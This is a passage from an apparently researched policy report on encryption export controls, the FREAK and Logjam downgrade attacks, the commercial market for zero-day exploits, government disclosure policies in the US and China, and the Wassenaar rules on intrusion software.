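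Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. In their 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers complained that he was relying on a decision that "no longer exists". According to a statement from Bernstein's side on the Politech mailing list, they promised at a hearing that October not to enforce the rules against cryptographers working together at conferences. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, records that Patel ruled against Bernstein in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. She did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional. Other judges may still find her earlier rulings persuasive but are not bound by them.

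The third case produced an appeals court ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. A district judge decided that source code was too functional to deserve full protection as speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court did not strike down the export controls. It sent the case back for a decision under the new rules and said national security could sometimes outweigh the interest in speech.

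### The weak keys left behind

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on which encryption to use. In the 1990s engineers included weak "export-grade" options in the standard so that American servers could talk to browsers sold abroad. Some of these options used 512-bit public keys to set up the connection. Public keys must be much longer than the keys discussed earlier, because mathematical shortcuts can break them without trying every possibility. After 2000 there was little reason to keep the weak options, but much software still included them.

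In March 2015 a team including researchers at INRIA and Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A server that still offered it replied with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could break that key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many connections. When the attack was announced, about 37 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept export-grade encryption.

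Two months later, an overlapping team described Logjam, an attack that used a weakness in the connection standard itself. It targeted Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Most of the work in breaking a 512-bit version depends only on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for one such prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable.

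Both attacks required a position on the network between the victim and the website, which limited whom a criminal could target. Browser makers and website operators then removed or blocked the weak options. Vermeer notes that in 2023 researchers also found flaws linked to export-grade encryption outside the web, in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

### Did the controls fail?

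The controls did not keep strong encryption from people determined to have it. PGP was already available abroad, and a careful criminal or foreign army could choose from many other products. But Vermeer concludes that the controls "very likely limited" the spread of strong encryption around the world. The NSA had mainly hoped to slow its adoption by ordinary users.

There is good evidence that they had this effect in the 1990s, including the 40-bit software that Netscape and Microsoft supplied even to Americans. A study by Commerce and the NSA, neither of which opposed the controls, found that the controls might have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software.

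It is harder to show that the controls delayed encryption by default for a whole decade. The 40-bit arrangement dated from 1992, and most private customers were free to buy stronger products by early 2000. Yet Google did not encrypt Gmail connections by default until 2010, and about half of the pages loaded in Firefox were still unencrypted at the start of 2017. Export law can't explain most of the delay after 2000. Website owners had to pay for certificates, encryption used computing power that was then expensive, and few users asked for it. The controls may have helped establish the habit of leaving traffic unencrypted, but nobody has measured how much.

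The benefit to intelligence agencies is even less certain. If the controls kept foreign companies and smaller governments from encrypting their messages for several years, the NSA could have learned a great deal, but the public record does not show which messages it read as a result or what difference they made. Other countries' spies could exploit the same weak products, including those used by Americans. The dispute also left many engineers and companies distrustful of the NSA, and Vermeer argues that later attempts to put back doors into encryption standards made this distrust worse.

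Key recovery was the administration's clearest failure. It had allowed 56-bit exports to give firms time to build a worldwide system through which governments could obtain keys. By the end of 1998 it had stopped requiring firms' plans for that system, and its Wassenaar partners had not adopted the idea. The Commerce Department then began to praise "recoverable" products, such as routers and firewalls that let a company's own network administrator read the company's traffic. Businesses already had reasons to buy these products, and police could ask the company for the data.

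## The trade in secret software flaws

As encryption spread after 2000, police and intelligence agencies came to rely more on breaking into the phones and computers where people read their messages. They need exploits to do that, and often a zero-day if the target installs patches promptly. Agencies find some zero-days themselves and buy others.

A researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, or sell it, usually for more, to someone who will keep it secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites an estimate that governments and criminals pay about ten times as much as bounty programmes, largely because they are buying a reliable, working exploit, while a software maker often needs only a description of the flaw.

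People who find flaws typically sell them to intermediaries rather than to the final user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, which draws on an instructor who regularly sells exploits. Some intermediaries are exploit brokers, which either match finders with customers for a commission or buy flaws and resell them. Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, also names large defence contractors such as Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among the buyers.

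### One sale completed and one lost

Charlie Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, gave a rare account of the trade from the seller's side. In June 2005 Miller, who had worked for the NSA for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program that let an attacker break in over a network. He then spent months in a dispute with the NSA over whether it was classified, and could not offer it to anyone until July 2006.

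A friend whose company had government contacts took the exploit to several agencies in return for 10 per cent of the price. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. But the buyer would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. It did not yet work on that version, so Miller handed over the code for the buyer to try to adapt.

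Two weeks later the buyer was still testing, and Miller, still unpaid, no longer had sole possession of his secret. He posted a hash of the exploit, a short string of characters computed from the file, in a bogus message to a public mailing list. Nobody could reconstruct the exploit from the hash, but Miller could prove he had held the file on that date by producing it. Three days later he settled for $50,000, to be paid whether or not the code worked on the version in question.

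Miller could not prove what he had without giving some of it away. If a seller reveals that a flaw first appeared in a certain version of a program, the buyer can compare that version with the one before and may find the flaw without paying. To get round this, Miller suggested that the buyer use its own discs to install the software on the seller's computer, watch the seller break in over a cable, and let the seller take the computer home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive.

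Miller's other sale failed because it took too long. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint and asked Miller to help sell it. They received offers as low as $5,000 before a foreign security company agreed to pay $12,000. Microsoft patched the flaw 24 days after its discovery, before the deal closed.

### Payment while the secret lasts

By the 2010s sellers and buyers had worked out contracts that dealt with some of these problems. In July 2015 someone published the stolen emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Tsyrklevich (2015) used them in *Hacking Team* to reconstruct how the company bought exploits.

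One of Hacking Team's regular suppliers was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold exploits for Flash, Adobe's software for playing video and animation in browsers. The company bought the first in October 2013 for $45,000. It agreed to pay $20,000, then $15,000 and $10,000 in later months, provided nobody had patched the flaw. It had three days to test the code against the systems Toropov had listed. The company had suggested flying him to Milan to watch, but he trusted it to run the tests without him.

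The instalments served as a warranty and gave the seller a reason to keep quiet, at least until the last payment. In April 2015 Toropov sold Hacking Team another Flash exploit for $39,000. When a patch appeared within a month, he replaced the exploit free of charge.

Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, in which he promised not to sell the exploit to anyone else. Tsyrklevich infers that Toropov probably often resold the exploits he sold non-exclusively. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, wanted $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for shared use. Exclusivity is hard to enforce because a seller who deletes every copy of the code still knows how the flaw works.

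Many sellers would deal only with governments, so Hacking Team struggled to find good exploits. The American broker Netragard advertised its programme as open only to US buyers, which was a kind of private export control. Hacking Team got round it by using an American company as its agent, with Netragard's knowledge. Netragard later dealt with Hacking Team directly.

### Advertised prices

The Miller and Hacking Team documents record actual negotiations. Most later figures come from advertisements by brokers seeking exploits. Zerodium, which the founder of the French exploit firm VUPEN set up in 2015, published a price list. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, made similar offers, and so did Operation Zero, a Russian broker that the United States later sanctioned.

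| Date | Buyer | Highest offer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | iPhone |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million | Android phone, with no action by its user |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | iPhone or Android phone |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | iPhone, with no action by its user |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | $4 million | Telegram messaging app |
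| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions, a UAE start-up | $20 million | Any smartphone, by text message |

These offers are weak evidence of what anyone pays. They are maximums, usually for a chain of several exploits that together take over a device. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that most exploits for government customers sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and that sellers commonly exaggerated their prices to anyone who might publish them. Yet one firm said it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list. A broker's list shows what it offers people who find flaws, so the agency that eventually buys the exploit may pay much more.

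Asking prices are not much more reliable as a guide to what buyers pay. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit that Netragard had offered at $100,000. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International cut its price for a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, and Hacking Team still seems not to have bought it.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that the labour for each exploit cost about $30,000, assuming 30 days to find a flaw, 22 days to write the exploit and a researcher on $150,000 a year, plus overheads. The estimate excludes equipment and searches that found nothing. They attributed most of an exploit's price to scarcity and to its value to the user.

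The privacy researcher Soghoian (2012) argued that Google and Microsoft would never be able to outbid the US government for software flaws. Software makers have since raised their rewards. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million. That is still well below the largest broker offers, but a researcher who sells to Apple can discuss the work publicly and need not worry about who will use the flaw.

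### How long a flaw stays secret

While a government keeps a software flaw secret, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it to attack people who use the software. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure that risk.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a research group whose name they withheld. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The group had held back another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching public databases and mailing lists to see whether anyone else had disclosed it.

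The records for 127 of the exploits were complete enough to estimate how long the flaw stayed secret. The average was 6.9 years, and half became public within about five. A quarter stayed secret for 18 months or less, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. The researchers also calculated that if a stockpile's owner removed exposed exploits once a year, outsiders would disclose a median of 5.76 per cent of the stockpile each year.

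Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws that people had reported to software makers. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Then they counted how many flaws at least two independent parties had reported. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5 per cent, but its records were poor. For example, the records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw that two teams discovered within days of each other in 2014.

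Herr and colleagues' first version, published that July, reported higher rates, reaching 19.6 per cent for 2016. They corrected it in October because some of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

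The two studies' results differ partly because they sampled different flaws. The RAND group chose flaws that were useful for breaking into targets, and skilled people may have found many of them by reading obscure code. Herr and colleagues used bug reports, which include more flaws found by fuzzing, in which a program feeds software junk data until it crashes. Anyone can run a similar tool and find the same flaw. The studies also counted different events. RAND looked for public disclosure of a privately held flaw, while Herr and colleagues counted any two independent reports of the same flaw, usually made before a patch came out.

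Neither method can detect when a foreign intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is the case that should worry a government most. Both studies also predate AI models that can find many flaws, and these models may have made rediscovery more common.

If an agency hoards 100 exploits for five years, and each year outsiders find a proportion *r* of those that are still secret, then 100 × (1 − *r*)⁵ will still be secret at the end.

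| Found each year | Basis | Still secret after five years | Found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | RAND, yearly median | 74 | 26 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, overall | 51 | 49 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 29 | 71 |

The constant rate is a simplification, especially for the bug reports. More than 60 per cent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first, and the count usually ended soon afterwards because the flaw was patched. Nobody knows how many more people would have found those flaws over five years without a patch.

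The RAND result in the table conflicts with RAND's own estimate of how long exploits last. About half of the 127 exploits had become public after five years, whereas the yearly rate in the table implies about a quarter. If the rate of discovery is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that outsiders find about 13.5 per cent each year, close to the overall figure from Herr and colleagues. The two RAND results probably differ because the lifespan estimate left out exploits whose fate was unclear and those that had stopped working when the maker rewrote its code. The yearly rate is also the median of results that varied widely. The lifespan estimate is the better guide for a stockpile that an agency keeps for years, so RAND's findings are closer to those of Herr and colleagues than the best-known figures suggest.

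### The US equities process

US officials decide whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process began in secret around 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017.

An agency that acquires a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends whether to disclose it. Other agencies can object. A board of members from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security then considers the case. It tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that disagrees can take the matter to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. The board reviews the flaws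 it has kept secret every year.

Under the charter, members should consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence or policing, and consider whether the government could get the same information another way. They also have to consider the damage to American companies and foreign relations if the public learned that the government had known about the flaw.

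Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if flaws last long enough and others seldom find them, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the ones the NSA holds. It also quoted two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who thought the disclosure process "ill-equipped" to settle such technical and operational questions.

Secret flaws can be exposed by theft as well as by rediscovery. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals or foreign agents can use stolen code immediately. Herr and colleagues point out that one of the exposed flaws made possible the WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in May 2017. A calculation based only on rediscovery would have understated the danger of keeping that flaw secret.

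The charter also allows agreements with foreign partners or private companies to keep a flaw out of the process. In an earlier case, in 2016, the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. Sellers have good reason to offer such terms, since disclosure would end their sales to everyone else.

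In early 2025 the US government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten that it had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it had kept secret, so the figure shows little about how strict the board is.

### China's 48-hour rule

China requires companies to report flaws to the state whether or not the state has paid for them. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that makes or supplies network products in China must report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws too, but the 48-hour deadline applies only to companies.

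Chinese researchers normally may not publish details of a flaw before a patch is available. They also may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. This second rule is in effect an export control on knowledge, and it means Chinese researchers cannot lawfully sell flaws to foreign brokers.

Quick reporting can help defenders, because the ministry can warn operators of important networks. But few makers can fix a serious flaw in 48 hours, so the state will often learn how to break into a product before its users can protect themselves. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. That is plausible, though Chinese hackers were already skilled at finding zero-days themselves.

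Officials have also pressured companies that found flaws in other people's software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the tool, as security researchers usually do. The ministry suspended a security partnership with the division for six months because the division had not told the government promptly.

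### The regulator as customer

A government that wants to restrict this trade has to restrict its own suppliers. Ablon and Bogart write that governments have "massive buyer power", and cite a news report that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013. They suggest that a government could control prices better if it co-ordinated its purchases. It could also refuse to buy from brokers who supply abusive regimes. But an agency that needs a way into a particular phone may have only one possible seller, and may be reluctant to drive that seller away.

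Governments have a reasonable case for buying flaws. Breaking into one suspect's phone threatens fewer people than storing everyone's keys, as the Clipper scheme would have done. And if software contains so many flaws that another can always be found, disclosing one protects the public only slightly.

When governments buy flaws, public money rewards secrecy. Schneier argues that the search for flaws used to make software safer because finders mainly gained recognition, which they could get only by disclosing what they had found. A market that pays well gives finders a reason to stay silent and government buyers a reason to leave the software unpatched, including the copies that their own citizens and hospitals use.

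Licensing would not remove this conflict, and might give the government another advantage as a buyer. Encryption exporters had to send copies of their classification requests to the NSA, and exploit sellers could expect similar interest in their applications. A broker who described a zero-day in a licence application would reveal part of it to a government that might want to use or buy it. Export licensing would also not cover domestic sales. An American researcher can sell a zero-day to an American agency without an export licence, and a contract can then keep it out of the equities process.

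## The 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software and the objections to them

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, European governments came under pressure over spying tools their companies had sold abroad. Documents from the fallen governments showed that Gamma, a British firm, had offered Egypt software for breaking into computers. Amesys, a French firm, had allegedly sold Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic, and France opened a judicial inquiry into the firm in 2012 after human rights groups complained. Hacking Team also had repressive customers, including Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, according to company files leaked later.

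Campaigners wanted export controls partly because lawsuits had achieved little. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), written with the EFF, Human Rights Watch and other groups, describes court cases that brought publicity but uncertain redress. Under a licensing rule, officials could examine a sale beforehand and punish firms that sold without permission. Such controls had some precedent. In 2012 Wassenaar members had agreed to control devices that intercept calls by imitating a mobile phone mast, and Britain had required a licence for at least one Gamma product because it contained encryption.

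In December 2013 the members added two categories to their dual-use list. France proposed the one on monitoring internet traffic, and Britain proposed the one on hacking tools. Britain originally called its targets "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment" (Omanovic, 2013, *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*), but the final text used the term "intrusion software" for the software involved.

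### What the text covered

Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques that make a running program harder to hijack. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, and a sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

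Second, the software must extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. A typical phone exploit meets both conditions. The library script described earlier probably meets only the second. It copies private records, but it does not hide from a monitoring tool or defeat a countermeasure, because the library's program lacked a check.

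The members excluded several kinds of product from the definition, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to find lost devices. They also decided not to control intrusion software itself, so the three new entries, confirmed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013), apply only to related items. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study for the campaign group Access, Anderson examined the sales brochures and manuals of Gamma and Hacking Team to see which products the entries would cover.

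| Entry | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | Hacking Team's Network Injector, which delivers spyware over a network |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | The console from which an officer operates Hacking Team's spyware |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Technical help in building spyware for a customer |

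The table does not include the spyware that ends up on a victim's phone. According to *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, people involved in the drafting told Privacy International, a British campaign group, that they left it out deliberately so that researchers and antivirus companies would remain free to send each other malware samples. The drafters therefore tried to control the equipment that a government customer uses to create spyware, deliver it and send it commands.

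The third entry departed from this plan because it controlled the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself. A researcher could send an exploit to a colleague abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain how to write it. Two general notes in the Wassenaar lists reduced the problem. One exempts software that anyone can buy or download and install without much help from the supplier. The other exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research. Neither covers unpublished work that researchers share in confidence, which is how people usually handle unfixed flaws.

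Some readers thought the new entries also covered zero-days. The legal website Just Security raised that possibility, then reported that experts from the negotiations had denied that this was the intention. The confusion was understandable because, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out, the idea of intrusion software implicitly involves vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

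The French proposal became entry 5.A.1.j, on "IP network surveillance", and caused much less trouble. It covers only systems that can do five things. A system must be able to analyse traffic at the level of individual applications, extract content and information about who is communicating, and index the results, all on a network as large as a national internet backbone. It must also be designed to search by personal details such as a name or phone number, and to map a person's or group's contacts. Systems designed for marketing or managing network quality are exempt.

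An engineer can check a product against that list, and few ordinary products meet all five conditions. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) found that the entry was widely accepted. That may be because it covered so little. Anderson saw no sign that it would apply to most of the traffic-inspection and wiretapping equipment whose sale to repressive governments had caused controversy.

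### The American proposal

BIS published its version on 20 May 2015. The law did not require it to consult the public, because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows that BIS consulted the public anyway because it did not know how the rule would affect businesses. BIS received 264 comments.

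BIS copied the Wassenaar definition but attached stricter conditions. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would apply unless the US government was the customer. BIS also withdrew the exemption for mass-market software, to match its treatment of encryption. Products containing encryption would still need the separate encryption review, including the submissions to the National Security Agency at Fort Meade.

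The bureau promised to look favourably on exports to most foreign offices of US companies, to established business partners in friendly countries and to government agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case and take human rights into account. But it would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides inside a computer's operating system.

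BIS later published answers to common questions. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, quoted many of them in a comment disputing the proposal. The bureau explained that a zero-day exploit needed no licence on its own. The presumption of refusal applied to products that contained such exploits or were specially designed to deliver them. A broker could therefore have sold a zero-day exploit alone to a foreign government without a licence, while a testing firm that built the same exploit into its product would probably have been unable to export it.

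BIS could also ask an applicant for the source code behind these functions, which might have revealed the flaw itself.

### Three cases

A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. Commercial products such as Canvas and Core Impact, and the free tool Metasploit, supply testers with exploits and deliver them to the target. These products fit the description in entry 4.D.4, but Anderson concluded that Metasploit was exempt under the Wassenaar text because it was available to the public. A commercial product might also be exempt if it was on open sale, but might not be if its maker sold it only to vetted customers and gave them plenty of support.

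The US proposal went further. BIS named penetration-testing products as an example of what it meant to control, and commercial ones would have needed licences because the mass-market exemption would not have applied. Free, published tools would still have been exempt under the general exclusion for published material.

In remarks that Bratus quoted, Iván Arce, a co-founder of the company behind Core Impact, illustrated the practical effect with a US company whose foreign subsidiary wants to use Canvas to check its 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters would have to obtain a licence before sending the program, or run the test from the United States, probably after relaxing some of the network's defences. Arce expected a licence to take from days to several weeks, during which criminals could exploit the flaw. BIS intended to issue broad licences for such cases, which would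 have shortened the wait for firms that already held one.

The Wassenaar rules could also affect private reports of flaws. Suppose an American researcher privately reports a flaw in a German company's industrial control system. The drafters told Privacy International that the rules would not cover such reports. BIS agreed that the researcher could send a description of the flaw, its causes and a working exploit without a licence. But the researcher might need a licence to include information on how to make an exploit that reliably defeats the system's protections, unless the parties intended to publish that information.

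Bratus argued that the manufacturer needs exactly that information. Engineers often give a flaw low priority if existing protections seem to block it. If they receive only a sample exploit, they may write a patch that stops the sample but leaves the underlying weakness. Manufacturers of power station equipment also have good reason to keep such details private, since their customers may be unable to install a patch quickly. The proposed rule would have made it easier to send attack instructions intended for publication than instructions that everyone meant to keep secret.

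Security software that alters running programs is the hardest of the three cases. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of BlackIce, an early personal firewall that installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows so that its own code could inspect what was happening. Microsoft's Detours library lets programmers redirect other programs in a similar way, and both security engineers and malware authors use it.

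Bratus and colleagues thought Detours plainly met the definition. But changing an execution path satisfies only the second condition, and a program must also evade monitoring or defeat a countermeasure. Anderson listed BlackIce among the products not covered. BIS likewise said antivirus programs and automatic updaters were outside its rule, because they work alongside a computer's protections without defeating them.

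Hot-patching, which means repairing software while it is running, is a better example for the critics. Engineers use it on servers that have to run without interruption. The repair program must search the computer's memory for code that ASLR has put in an unpredictable place. If "defeating" ASLR describes a technical result rather than a hostile purpose, the repair program counts as intrusion software, and the tools for creating and delivering it may need licences.

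### Why researchers objected

Bratus and colleagues objected mainly that the definition described common programming techniques and treated them as evidence of bad intent. They thought that controlling only the surrounding tools did not help much, because programmers make progress by turning manual work into tools. They were particularly concerned about automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds a flaw and writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is dangerous. Developers can use the results to decide which bugs to fix first. Such a program is designed to create intrusion software, so entry 4.D.4 fits it closely.

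They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning programs designed to send someone's data elsewhere without informed permission from the data's creator or from the computer's user or administrator. This definition is much closer to what the campaigners objected to, and it would not cover most penetration testing, because the client has agreed to it. But the code doesn't show whether anyone has consented, so officials would have to judge from the design and marketing whether the maker expected customers to spy on people without their knowledge. They might be able to do that for Hacking Team's products, but perhaps not for a general remote-access tool.

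Large companies were more worried about communication among their own staff. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the proposal would force the company to request thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences. Google's engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. BIS confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company, and under the deemed-export rule, a conversation in California could also need a licence if one of the engineers was a foreign citizen. Google wanted permanent exceptions for sharing information with its own engineers and for reporting flaws to manufacturers. It also wanted Wassenaar members to change the text of the 2013 rules.

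Universities faced the same difficulty and had fewer lawyers to help them with it. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and some of their work depended on confidential information from manufacturers. For example, Bratus could study the security of electricity-grid equipment only after signing a nondisclosure agreement, which kept the work from qualifying as published. Paid training courses at security conferences had a similar problem, because instructors usually did not publish their materials.

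Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, also warned that the rules would slow the exchange of technical details that defenders rely on. In Errata Security's *My BIS/Wassenaar comment* (2015), Robert Graham told BIS that he would not have built BlackIce or his other security tools under such rules, because the cost and legal danger would have been too high. He added that the security industry had spent two months reading BIS's answers and consulting lawyers without working out exactly what the rules meant, and that they were so loosely worded that they seemed to control everything.

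Most of these objections were predictions about a rule that never took effect, made by people with an interest in avoiding regulation. A few reports described actual harm from the Wassenaar text. The blog RCE Security described a student who could not publish a full dissertation because the definitions were unclear. This was strange because published technology is exempt from the controls, but the exemption does little for people who are afraid to rely on it.

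The best-known case involved HP, which ran Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into popular devices and programs. In September 2015 HP withdrew from the contest planned for Tokyo that November, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time in Wassenaar countries. Contestants hand over an explanation of their technique along with the exploit, and the technology entry could cover that explanation. Japan had already adopted the Wassenaar text, so the stricter American draft could not have been the only reason for HP's decision.

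### Support for narrower rules

Many human rights groups agreed with much of this criticism but still wanted controls. In their joint comment with Anderson, they asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption and broadly permit penetration-testing products for non-government users. They also wanted the technology entry to apply only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. An American engineer would then need a licence to help a foreign police force build spyware, but not to send a flaw report to a German manufacturer.

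They thought that commercial spyware was unusually well suited to licensing. Firms such as Hacking Team sold expensive systems to a small number of governments and had to keep updating the software because antivirus companies kept learning to detect it. Anderson pointed out that this contact would let a supplier notice if a customer moved the system or changed how it was used. A government could also learn from licence applications who was selling what to whom, even if it approved every sale. The groups admitted that controls would not stop suppliers outside the Wassenaar countries, but argued that products made inside those countries were often more sophisticated.

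The groups also objected to the United States going further than its partners. Foreign firms made many of the systems at issue, so extra American restrictions would mainly burden American companies and researchers. The EFF, which had signed the joint comment, noted separately that Britain's version of the rules did not affect fuzzing, phone jailbreaking or vulnerability reporting.

The EU adopted the 2013 entries fairly quickly, according to Korzak, and then turned to whether its members were applying them consistently. Canada also added all four, as Global Affairs Canada's *Order amending the Export Control List* (2013) shows. Britain had commercial reasons to be careful, since it was spending £860 million over five years on cyber security and wanted to become a leading exporter of security products. British officials would tell firms whether a particular product needed a licence, taking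 into account what it was designed to do.

The calmer reception in Europe suggests that much of the American dispute was about BIS's additions. European governments kept the mass-market exemption, and EU law has no close equivalent of the deemed-export rule. But the calmer reception does not prove that the Wassenaar wording was sound. Firms and researchers had to trust officials to interpret a broad text sensibly, and HP was unwilling to trust them in Japan.

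The US government eventually accepted that the wording was part of the problem. It dropped the 2015 proposal and, according to testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), asked the other Wassenaar members to delete the technology entry. The members kept the entry but agreed to exemptions in 2017, and BIS introduced its own controls in 2021.

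## The intrusion rules rewritten, 2016 to 2022, and their results

Many critics objected to the 2013 Wassenaar text itself, so BIS could not have satisfied them by dropping its stricter additions and adopting the text as the Europeans had. A milder American rule also would not have changed the law in Germany or Japan, where the critics had colleagues. Hall (2016), in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, reports that Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that virtually all the comments were negative. Over a hundred members of Congress had already asked the White House to intervene. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States had proposed deleting the control on technology for developing intrusion software, a change that any one of the other 40 Wassenaar members could block.

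From June 2016, Katie Moussouris, by then head of her own firm, Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland also advised the government's delegation to the talks as technical experts. In *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, Moussouris gave the example of defenders in several countries shutting down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They need to send each other the attackers' control software and their own analysis of it during the attack, but a licence could take days or weeks.

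### What the members refused and what they accepted

The members met in Vienna in December 2016 and kept the technology entry. *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (Abdollah, 2016) reported the meeting as a defeat for the Obama administration, although the members narrowed the entries for equipment and software. The 2013 wording covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. This arguably included a tool that defenders had built to study captured malware by exchanging messages with it. The new wording replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", the security industry's term for how an attacker sends orders to infected machines.

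The Wassenaar Arrangement lists this change among the amendments of its 2016 meeting, although BIS and several later accounts date it to 2017. The new wording also appears in slides from July 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). In the slides, John King, a British official, gave a further reason for not controlling intrusion software itself: any infected computer or phone that crossed a border might then break export law. King also listed bug bounty reports and malware samples as uncontrolled, so British officials already read the text more narrowly than its critics did.

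In December 2017 the members added much of that interpretation to the list. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or co-ordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means giving the people responsible for handling an attack the information they need.

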